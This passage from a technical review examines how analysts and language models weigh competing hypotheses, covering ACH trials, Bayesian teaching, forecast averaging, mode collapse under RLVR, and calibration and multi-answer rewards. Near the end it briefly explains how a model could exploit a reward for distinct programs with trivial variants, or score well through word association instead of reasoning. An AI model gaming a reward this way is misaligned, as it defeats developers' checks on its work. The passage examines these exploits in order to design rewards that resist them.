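These gains look less impressive next to some very simple guesses. Guessing 25 percent for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, and repeating the population shares while ignoring all twelve facts would have been off by 9.5. The population shares alone, which most of the ACH group left out, were therefore nearly as accurate as fifty analysts combined, although they point to the wrong tribe as the most likely. Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount, because it pulls them towards 25 percent. But only the analysts'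 averages became better at ranking the tribes, so their judgments did contain some information.

British government bodies have taught variants of ACH. A 2013 Ministry of Defence handbook has analysts estimate how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is the probability used in Bayes' rule. The estimates are then converted to scores from 0 to 4 and added up, as Dhami and colleagues describe. Any probability under 10 percent scores 0, so evidence that nearly rules out a hypothesis gets the same score as evidence that is only unlikely under it.

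The Cabinet Office's version scores items of evidence by how well they separate the hypotheses. An experiment tested it with a case adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. The method had no significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias or were swayed by the order of the information. But the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

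Trials outside intelligence work have found no benefit either. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021) gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them choose six questions from a list of 24. Both the ACH group and a group that had only read about biases preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so ACH had little confirmation bias to reduce. The students also didn't apply the method properly.

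In Otzipka and Volbert's *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026), 159 people with some knowledge of credibility assessment acted as expert witnesses in a child abuse case. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the other side, and using the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) didn't change this. The control group used the standard German approach, which already includes testing alternative hypotheses, so the study compared a more structured method with a less structured one.

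Even the layout of the table may be a mistake. In an experiment with 161 students and staff at a UK university, most people who saw the hypotheses as columns, as Heuer recommended, chose the hypothesis with the most support, even though it also had more evidence against it. Most people who saw the hypotheses as rows did not. The bias toward supporting evidence may also be less common among professionals than Heuer assumed. Of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides without ACH training, and only 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone.

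Short training in probability has a better record than ACH. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in forecasting tournaments over four years. Those tournaments scored people on how accurate their probabilities were, which ACH does not do. ACH gets people to write down the hypotheses and look at more of the evidence, but its method for turning evidence into weights is too crude to make use of either.

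### How well language models update

Many language models can do the multiplication, which gives them an advantage over the analysts. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using a game of twenty questions and an invented science of proteins in which a model has to classify a protein from a series of measurements. They also looked for contradictions in the models' stated probabilities. For example, a model that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns 1.

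The models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact posterior in the simpler protein problems and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. When they could also write and run programs, they came close to the right answer even in problems with no exact formula.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models used base rates quite accurately when solving a problem, which most of the ACH-trained analysts had failed to do. But the same models judged a person who reasoned that way in an equivalent case to be incompetent and immoral. A model reviewing another's work might therefore criticise a correct use of base rates.

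Models may also weigh evidence less well when it comes as a story. In simulated court cases, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found only moderate correlations between large models' beliefs and the Bayesian answers. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction dropped sharply. The order should make no difference under Bayes' rule, but it did even when the prompt told the models to follow the rule.

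A harder problem is evidence that partly overlaps, such as several news reports that draw on the same source. Prompts often tell a model to count each source only once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) examines when this is good advice. In its puzzles, two sources each produce three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65 percent of the time. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated. The last column assumes even prior odds.

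| Correlation between reports | Worth this many independent reports | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 65% |

Counting each source once is correct only in the last row. In the first row, it throws away two good reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 puzzles of that kind, and it moved their answers away from the right ones by about 21 percentage points (the mean squared error rose by 0.044). The rule itself produces almost exactly that error, so their answers must have been nearly perfect without the instruction. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, followed the rule in only 165 of the puzzles but became slightly more accurate. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

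For the strongest models, a rule of thumb can be worse than no instruction, at least when the prompt states how reliable the reports are and how much they overlap, as it did here. In the sales example, the model would have to estimate both itself, and if its estimates are bad, multiplying correctly won't fix them.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Language models can also learn to weigh evidence without stating any probabilities. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to do this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The simulated user then reveals which flight they wanted. The model has to work out the user's preferences from these choices. There are 624 possible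 users, each with a different set of preferences, such as a strong liking for low prices and no interest in the number of stops.

Each of the 624 possible sets of preferences is a rival explanation of the user's choices. The researchers wrote an ordinary program, the Bayesian Assistant, that starts with equal weights on all of them and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every choice. Tested on new sets of flights, it picked the right flight 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

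The language models learned much less from the user's choices. The best, Llama 3 70B, rose from 45 to 58 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45 to 51 percent, and several small models stayed at about 37 percent. People rose from 39 to 47 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much, nor did giving them thirty rounds instead of five. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everybody wants the cheapest option.

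The researchers then trained three small models in two ways. In Bayesian teaching, each model learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses in the early rounds. In oracle teaching, each model learned to imitate an assistant that knew the user's preferences and was always right. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
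|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant works better as a teacher than the oracle, even though it makes mistakes and the oracle never does. Nothing in the conversation can justify the oracle's correct answer in the first round, so a model that imitates the oracle has to learn from examples in which the same evidence leads to different answers. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on evidence that the model can also see.

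The training carried over to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, which the models had not been trained on, Gemma scored 66 percent after Bayesian teaching, 53 after oracle teaching and 37 without training. On a shopping task with real product descriptions, its scores were 73, 61 and 54 percent. The three conditions ranked in the same order for the other two models on both tasks. The gap between the teaching methods was usually smaller for shopping, and training directly on shopping worked better than either.

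With 500 real people as users, the Bayesian-taught models again did better than the oracle-taught ones, and even better than the Bayesian Assistant. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that people always choose according to their preferences, but real people often didn't. The untrained models did well from the first round because most people have predictable tastes, but didn't improve after that.

A model could learn to copy the Assistant's recommendations without holding anything like its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the trained models contain such beliefs. The Bayesian-taught Gemma made the same recommendation as the Assistant 84 percent of the time, and the oracle-taught Gemma did so 69 percent of the time. The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from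 the internal activity of both models.

They then altered that activity to insert a different belief, such as that the user prefers low prices. The Bayesian-taught model changed or kept its recommendation as the new belief required 77 percent of the time, while the oracle-taught model did so 52 percent of the time, which is about chance. So only the Bayesian-taught model seems to have used its beliefs to choose, and only in part. This result is much stronger evidence that a model is weighing several possibilities than varied answers would be.

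The beliefs also seem to be what still needs the most improvement. When a program calculated the best recommendation from each model's beliefs, agreement with the Assistant rose by nine points for the oracle-taught model but only two for the Bayesian-taught model. Qiu and colleagues also found that asking models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and letting a program choose the flight generally worked better than asking for a recommendation directly. It may therefore often be best for a language model to state its beliefs and leave the calculation to a program.

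The main limitation for causal questions is that the list of possible users was complete. Updating does not explain where hypotheses come from, as Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*. The models were also small and had not been trained to reason. Nobody knows yet how much Bayesian teaching would add to models that can already do the calculation when they reason. It might still help where nobody can write the calculation down.

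### Why averaging forecasts helps

A simpler approach is to collect several forecasts and average them, as with the fifty analysts. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 that sales will recover after a price cut, and sales do recover. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The average forecast is 0.6, and its squared error is 0.16. If sales don't recover, the forecasters' squared errors average 0.45 and the average forecast's is 0.36, so the average forecast's squared error is 0.09 lower in both cases.

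That gap is the spread of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. Both 0.9 and 0.3 are 0.3 away from 0.6, and 0.3² = 0.09. In general,

error of the average = average error − spread.

This holds because each forecaster's miss is the sum of two differences, the forecast minus the mean and the mean minus the outcome. Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero across the forecasters because their differences from the mean add up to zero.

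The average forecast can therefore never do worse than the forecasters do on average, and it does better whenever they disagree. But it can easily do worse than the best forecaster. When sales recovered, the forecaster who said 0.9 had an error of 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the average forecast. The average forecast beats every individual only if different forecasters are more accurate on different questions. If the two forecasters swap places on a second question that also turns out yes, each has an average error of 0.25 over the two questions, while the average forecast still has 0.16. Averaging gains nothing when forecasters always agree, so the errors that language models share limit the benefit of combining them.

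Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* with 70 language-model forecasters on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about real events. They sorted the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each made up of forecasters that had answered the same questions. In each group, they checked whether every pair of individually weaker models could together match the best one.

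A simple average of the two forecasts matched or beat the better member's Brier score in 66 percent of the 1,121 pairs, but it matched or beat the group's best model in only 6 percent. Weights fitted to half of the questions and tested on the other half raised these figures to 96 and 28 percent. With fitted weights, 11 of the 16 groups had at least one pair of weaker models that matched or beat the best model. The count was 12 groups for teams of three and 11 for teams of four or five, so larger teams added little.

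The figure of 11 groups makes combining look easier than it is. The researchers found the successful pairs by looking at the test results, and with about seventy pairs per group, some would succeed by luck. They also split the data at random between fitting and testing, so closely related parts of one question could end up in both sets. The fitted weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can also correct a pair whose probabilities tend to be too high or too low. Peng and colleagues report that correcting single models in this way doesn't generally explain the gains. Still, the method did especially well on financial questions, where the best models had little skill to improve on. Their Brier scores were 0.21 to 0.25, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25.

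Other research suggests that adding a somewhat weaker model that makes different mistakes may improve the average more than adding another strong one.

Bayes' rule can update the weights used in averaging. A price cut in one branch might have a 0.9 chance of bringing its customers back if the price rise caused the fall in sales, and a 0.3 chance if the competitor caused it. With equal weights on the two explanations, the forecast is 0.6. If the customers do come back, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the price rise to 0.75, and the forecast for the same price cut in a similar branch rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. A manager who had written down only the 0.6 could not calculate the new forecast.

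## Training a model to give several answers with probabilities

RLVR rewards only a correct answer, so it doesn't encourage a language model to list alternatives and their probabilities. Some researchers have therefore changed the reward to score a list of answers with a probability for each. This improves the lists, but sometimes makes the model's best single answer worse. The reward still depends only on the answers, and a language model can get those right without deriving them from a causal model.

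### How one answer takes over

In the puzzles about object B, where the truth was uncertain, a reward of 1 or 0 favoured always giving the most likely answer. Training can also narrow a model's outputs when several answers are equally right. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) explains this narrowing as a feedback loop.

Suppose the question is how to switch the machine on. A model answers "B" in 30 percent of its attempts, "A and B" in 10 percent, and something wrong in the rest. The average reward is 0.4, so each right attempt beats the average by 0.6. But "B" comes up three times as often, so training reinforces it three times as often. The total push is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "B" and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for "A and B". The lead of "B" grows, and the next push is more unequal still. In general, if two answers have probabilities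 p₁ and p₂ and their rewards beat the average by a₁ and a₂, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ changes at the rate

p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

Training reinforces right answers less as the wrong ones disappear, because a right answer's reward cannot exceed an average reward of 1. By then, though, one answer may be much more probable than the others.

Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small grid with two destinations that earned the same reward, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. Early in ordinary training, attempts reached both destinations, but by the end nearly all went to the one with more routes. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its original probabilities. This counteracts the narrowing, but the strength of the penalty needs careful tuning.

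### Does RLVR shrink what a model can reach?

A stronger claim is that RLVR makes some correct answers practically unreachable. Researchers usually test this by measuring, before and after RLVR, how many problems a model solves in one attempt and how many it solves at least once in 256 attempts. If the first number rises and the second falls, the model has become more reliable on some problems but no longer solves others even in 256 attempts.

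Three studies report both figures for mathematics problems. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B three times and tested it on olympiad problems and on an easier set. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematical version of the same model on one set of problems for 20 passes. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a much smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, on grade-school word problems.

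| Model and problems | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, olympiad, before and after training | 10.2% → 25.1% | 69.1% → 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, easier set, before and after training | 34.5% → 74.1% | 96.2% → 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard sets, from pass 5 to pass 20 | 37.3% → 37.7% | 75.2% → 70.6% |
| OLMo-2-1B, word problems, before and after training | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% |

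The model's reach shrank most clearly late in a long training run, when single-attempt accuracy had almost stopped improving. The drop in Zhou's olympiad result was much smaller, although all three runs ended below the original model. In the other two rows, the model's reach grew slightly.

Zhou argues that the losses fall mainly on problems the original model solves only rarely. Training typically samples about eight attempts at each problem and compares each one's reward with the average for the group. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, it has a 92 percent chance of solving it within 256 attempts. But 92 percent of groups of eight contain no success, so there is nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same model and can wipe out the rare solution before anyone has rewarded it. (Zhou counts about 650 lost problems of this kind in one table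 and about 200 lost problems of every kind in another. Both can't be right, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

To fix this, Zhou first gives the original model eight attempts at each problem. If at least one is right, training on that problem proceeds as usual. Otherwise, training only penalizes the model for drifting from its original probabilities. On the olympiad problems, this raised the 256-attempt figure to 73.0 percent and single-attempt accuracy to 29.0 percent, both better than with ordinary training.

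Chen and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis. A model that succeeds one time in eight is already practically certain to succeed within 256 attempts, so more training on that problem cannot meaningfully raise that chance but can still make its solutions less varied. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, it solved more problems within 256 attempts on hard tests than the original model did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that such problems offer no successful reasoning to reinforce. Presumably the training worked because Chen and colleagues give wrong attempts a reward of −1, which makes failed approaches less likely. They also found that ordinary training enabled the model to solve some new problems, but made it unable to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

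Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. Suppose a model picks algebra or geometry with equal probability. Algebra always solves 60 percent of the problems, geometry always solves the other 40 percent, and neither method solves the other's problems. The model gets 50 percent right in one attempt. Training favours algebra because it succeeds more often, and once the model uses it 90 percent of the time, single-attempt accuracy rises to 58 percent. But the chance of solving a geometry problem in one attempt drops from 50 to 10 percent, and the share of all problems solved within ten attempts drops from 99.9 to 86 percent.

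The proof assumes that the model uses the same mix of methods on every problem. A model can avoid the loss if it learns to recognise geometry problems, or if one of its methods does at least as well as the others on every problem.

Training can also help a model solve more problems by making single steps more reliable, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues. If a solution takes 20 steps and each succeeds 70 percent of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 1,250 tries. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds about once in eight. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that had no detectable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, which suggests that RLVR does more than reweight behaviors the model already had. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based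 LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved.

Long RLVR training therefore often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, though RLVR doesn't always have this effect. The loss is mostly of answers that were already rare. This matters for causal questions, where the less obvious explanation ("any two objects will do") may well be one of the rare ones. However, these experiments counted solved problems, so they are only indirect evidence about how many explanations a model would consider.

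### Adding a penalty for wrong confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the payment for a correct answer but also make the model state its confidence, and subtract a Brier penalty. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the model states confidence q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² when the answer is right and −q² when it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

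p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its average reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. In the machine puzzle, "B does it" with confidence 0.8 earns 0.64 on average, while the same answer with confidence 1 earns 0.60. "A and B are both needed" with confidence 0.2 earns 0.04.

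Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training scored only confidence, a model could get a perfect score every time by giving an obviously wrong answer with confidence 0. The choice of penalty matters too. Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the penalty is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which has no upper limit. If the best available answer has an even chance of being right, stating it with confidence 0.5 would give an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an obviously wrong answer with confidence 0 would give a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded rule such as the Brier score avoids this problem.

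They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from most of the questions. The model trained with RLVR got 63.0 percent right, and the one trained with RLCR got 62.1 percent. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. That gap was 0.37 for RLVR and 0.03 for RLCR. On six other sets of questions that the models had not trained on, it was 0.46 for RLVR, 0.40 for the original model and 0.21 for RLCR, which is an improvement but still a large error.

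RLCR also prompts the model to write an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, but the reward reduced the gap much more than this prompt did. Giving the RLVR model the same prompt reduced its gap only from 0.37 to 0.34, while leaving the analysis out of RLCR raised the gap from 0.03 to 0.09.

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single right-or-wrong result is a poor target for a probability. Its method rewards a model for giving better answers higher confidence than worse answers to the same question. However, correct ranking alone does not make the confidences accurate. For example, if two answers have true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 rank them correctly but are far too high.

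A model trained with RLCR still gives one answer at a time. If it answers "B does it" with a confidence of 0.8, the reader doesn't learn which other answers account for the remaining 0.2. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

### Rewarding a list

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends both rewards to lists of answers. The model writes one chain of thought that considers several possibilities, then gives a fixed number of answers, K. Under multi-answer RLVR, the reward is the number of those answers that appear in the answer key, or zero if the model repeats an answer. With K = 1 and one right answer, this is ordinary RLVR. With K = 3 and one right answer, the model earns 1 if that answer is anywhere on its list.

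Multi-answer RLCR adds a confidence for each answer and subtracts the average squared error:

number right − (1/K) × the sum of (qᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

In one of the paper's examples, a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a patient having tuberculosis, 0.3 to pneumonia and 0.3 to bronchitis. If the patient has exactly one illness, the possible rewards are as follows.

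| The patient has | Squared errors (tuberculosis, pneumonia, bronchitis) | Average error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 0.36, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Pneumonia | 0.16, 0.49, 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Bronchitis | 0.16, 0.09, 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Something else | 0.16, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.11 |

If the three probabilities are correct, the list earns an average reward of 0.78, compared with 0.60 for the same list with confidences of 1, 0 and 0. The model gets the highest average reward by listing the K most likely answers and giving each its true probability, so it no longer gains by leaving out pneumonia when tuberculosis is slightly more likely.

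Most of the reward comes from having the right answer somewhere on the list. Putting the highest confidence on it adds only 0.07. In multi-answer RLVR, which has no confidences, the order of the list doesn't affect the reward.

### Diagnoses, missing evidence and code

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to each question, using three kinds of question. The diagnosis questions describe a patient's symptoms and history, and every condition that is plausible given the description counts as correct. The missing-evidence questions are like those used for RLCR, but with at least one relevant paragraph always removed. The coding questions require short programs that pass tests.

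The table compares three ways of getting three answers under RLVR: sampling three times from a model trained to give one answer, asking that model for a list, and training a model to write lists.

| | Three samples | Asked for a list | Trained on lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: right answers per set | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Diagnosis: top-1 accuracy | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| Missing evidence: right answers per set | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
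| Missing evidence: top-1 accuracy | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Coding: right answers per set | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Coding: top-1 accuracy | 29% | 35% | 49% |

The training clearly helps more than just asking for a list, especially in coding. It also shortens the output, with a set of three diagnoses taking 677 tokens, compared with 1,191 for three separate samples, which mostly repeated each other's reasoning. The lists were more varied, too. Across thirty diagnoses of the same patient, the model trained to give lists named about eight different conditions, while the single-answer model named about four.

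The sizes of the gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The paper's formula for right answers per set divides by three, but the coding figures exceed 1, so they must be undivided counts. For what seems to be the same measurement, an appendix gives 0.68 and the main results give 0.79. When evidence is missing, the paper reports 0.17 right answers in three samples, fewer than the 0.19 expected from one.

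The main drawback is lower top-1 accuracy in diagnosis, which fell from 50 to 42 percent under RLVR and from 55 to 43 percent under RLCR. Part of the reason may be that the reward gives the model little or no incentive to put its best answer first. A doctor who wants a list of conditions to test for might accept the lower accuracy, but somebody who will act on the first answer should not. The model also has to give three answers even when one would do, and it writes them one after another, whereas separate samples can be generated in parallel.

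Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their structure differs, but their coding results show how weak this check can be. In one example, the model had to write a program that checks whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of its three programs turn the numbers into text and compare the lengths, and differ only in that one has extra intermediate steps. The third uses a different method, counting digits by repeatedly dividing by ten, but it wrongly finds no digits in the number 0.

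### When the right answer is missing from the list

On diagnosis, multi-answer RLCR calibrated the model well. The gap between confidence and accuracy for its top answer was 0.01, compared with 0.16 for multi-answer RLVR. When evidence was missing, the gap was 0.31 for multi-answer RLCR, worse than the 0.13 for single-answer RLCR.

This happened because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. That is correct only if the list is sure to contain the right answer, and these lists contained it less than 30 percent of the time. For most of these questions, the confidences should have added up to much less than 1.

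The reward does favour lower confidences. Suppose the top answer is right 19 percent of the time and each of the other two 4 percent. Confidences of 0.19, 0.04 and 0.04 would get an average reward of 0.19, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would get 0.13. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries. Puri and colleagues found that the model's habit of making its confidences add up to 1 was too strong for training to overcome. Their rules forbade totals above 1, but nothing prompted the model to try totals far below it.

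The trained model's probabilities again add up to 1 in an example where this makes even less sense. For a patient who was coughing up blood, the model gave pulmonary embolism 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20. The answer key listed nine conditions as correct, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism, so the probabilities of being in the key did not need to add up to 1.

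Including a fixed entry for "none of these" might help, because the model could assign it any probability not given to the listed answers. This matters a good deal for causal questions, where the list of explanations is often incomplete. For example, if a model explains a fall in sales by giving a price rise a probability of 0.6 and a competitor 0.4, it leaves no probability for any other cause.

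### Scoring rules as rewards for forecasting

These rewards suit forecasting because the outcomes eventually become known. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about the news, each with a different proper scoring rule. Each copy made its forecasts after reading summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, and its rule scored them against what happened. The researchers then tested the copies on 965 other questions.

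| Rule used as the reward | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Beta, stressing low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta, stressing probabilities near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 |

For comparison, giving every event a 28.5 percent chance, the rate at which the events happened, would score 0.204. All five rules improved the forecasts, and four of them did about equally well. The logarithmic rule causes no trouble here because the question fixes the event, so the model cannot choose something that is sure to be wrong.

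All five rules are proper, so in theory they reward the same behaviour, but they weight mistakes differently. For an event that happens, raising the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the Brier penalty by 0.24, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.17. Under the logarithmic score, the reductions are 0.59 and 2.30, so the second correction counts for about four times as much as the first. These differences affect what a model learns from a limited number of examples.

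Turtel and colleagues estimated how much of each model's improvement came from lower bias, more use of relevant information and less random noise. The Brier-trained model gained most from using relevant information, and the model trained with the logarithmic score had the least noise. When they trained each of these models three times, this contrast persisted, but the small differences in accuracy did not. A model that uses more information but is noisier may be the better choice for averaging several forecasts.

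Training on outcomes can also favour overconfident forecasts. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance and the model samples two forecasts, 0.8 and 1. If the event happens, the forecast of 1 has a squared error of 0, against 0.04 for the forecast of 0.8. If it doesn't, the errors are 1 and 0.64. The forecast of 1 therefore scores better four times out of five, and 0.8 is better on average only because the difference is so much larger in the remaining case. GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments, normally divides the differences in score within a group by their spread. With two forecasts, this would make every difference the same size, so training would favour the forecast of 1. Turtel and colleagues leave out the division to preserve the scoring rule's incentive, and Puri and colleagues also leave it out.

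Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much the randomness of single outcomes interferes with learning. Levy trained a small model on word problems with answers between 25 and 75, using either the real answers or random targets based on them. For example, an answer of 60 became a target of 100 with a probability of 60 percent and a target of 0 otherwise. In one of two runs, the model learned almost as well from the random targets as from the real answers, but in the other it did little better than a model rewarded only for the right format.

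Levy found that, for real events, prediction market prices worked better as training targets than yes-or-no outcomes. After training on these prices, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. But the small model was trained to match market prices, so this result is weaker evidence of how well it would predict the events themselves. Turtel and colleagues' results suggest that outcomes can also work as targets, given a larger model and thousands of questions.

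Market prices have another drawback for teaching rival explanations. Each price combines many traders' views into one number, so a model can learn to match it without learning why the traders disagree.

### What these rewards do not check

All of these rewards compare answers or probabilities with an answer key or an outcome, without checking the reasoning behind them. The model could list tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis because those words often appear near "coughing blood" in medical text. It would earn the same 0.82 as a model that worked out what each disease does to the lungs and what each predicts about the next test. In diagnosis, the answer key itself lists plausible conditions, so a model can get full marks without identifying what made the patient ill.

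The check for repeated answers doesn't solve this either. It compares wording, so it would count "a new competitor" and "lost trade to a rival" as two answers. The reward would also treat two causal models as the same answer if both attributed the fall in sales to the price rise, even if only one predicted that lowering the price would bring the customers back.

Good calibration doesn't show that a model is reasoning with competing causal models, as the example of the two people who gave 0.8 for object B illustrates. Puri and colleagues showed that training can make a model list more of the right answers, and sometimes attach reasonable probabilities to them. But they did not test whether the model's predictions change correctly when somebody reports a new result.

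### A reward for distinct causal models

The closest existing work uses causal graphs, which are diagrams that show which variables affect which others. *HypoSpace* (2025) gives a language model the results of some interventions and samples many proposed graphs from it. It measures how many of these graphs fit the results, how many are repeats, and what share of all the fitting graphs the model found. The tasks are small enough for a computer to list every graph that fits.

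Sinha and colleagues used these tasks to test their remedy for narrowing, which divides each reward by how common the answer is within its group. If half of the attempts give the same correct graph, each one earns 1/0.5 = 2, while a correct graph that appears in a quarter of attempts earns 4. This removes the advantage of being common. With the best of fifteen combinations of settings, the trained model found 44 percent of the possible graphs, compared with 16 percent after ordinary training. The other combinations ranged from about 18 to 42 percent.

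This reward does pay for different causal structures, but it doesn't ask the model to weigh them. A fuller version would have to combine it with the programs from the Blicket procedure and a proper scoring rule:

1. The model writes each explanation as a program that predicts the result of any intervention, and gives it a weight. It also gives a weight to "none of these".
2. A computer rejects the programs that the results so far rule out and merges those that always make the same predictions.
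3. Somebody carries out interventions that the model has not seen, and a proper scoring rule grades the combined forecast.

The scoring in the last step is important because rewarding distinct programs alone would be easy to exploit. For example, "B does it, except when there is a teacup on the machine" fits all the evidence and differs from "B does it" on one intervention. A model could produce dozens of such variants. If the score depends on the forecasts, a variant raises the score only if it improves the forecasts.

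The model also has to forecast the joint results of repeated interventions, because a single trial can't distinguish rival explanations from randomness. Suppose it forecasts two trials with B alone. If it gives 0.8 to "B always works" and 0.2 to "B never works alone", it should give 0.8 to two successes and 0.2 to two failures. If it instead treats each trial as having an independent 0.8 chance of success, it should give 0.64 to two successes, 0.04 to two failures and 0.32 to one of each. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, two successes give the first forecast a score of 0.08 and the second 0.23. Two failures give them 1.28 and 1.43. The first forecast therefore scores better whenever the machine is reliable, since both trials then have the same result. If one trial succeeds and the other fails, the second forecast rightly scores better.

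Such a reward needs a system on which somebody can run interventions, so it would work for simulated machines, greenhouses and data centres but not for last March's sales. Developers would have to train the skill in simulations and hope that it carries over. The Bayesian teaching of Qiu and colleagues did carry over from flights to hotels, but those tasks had nearly the same form. Explaining a fall in sales differs much more from operating a simulated machine, particularly because the model would have to decide for itself which causes to list.

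## Training a model to question its first explanation

When developers reward only a language model's answers and probabilities, the model has to find its own way of reaching them. Developers can also train the intermediate steps, including which test the model runs next, whether it rechecks its reasoning, and when it abandons an idea. Much of this work tries to make models doubt their first explanation. Some of it succeeds, but the usual measures count how often a model changes its line of reasoning, which it can do many times without ever using a second causal model.

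### Wason's hidden rule

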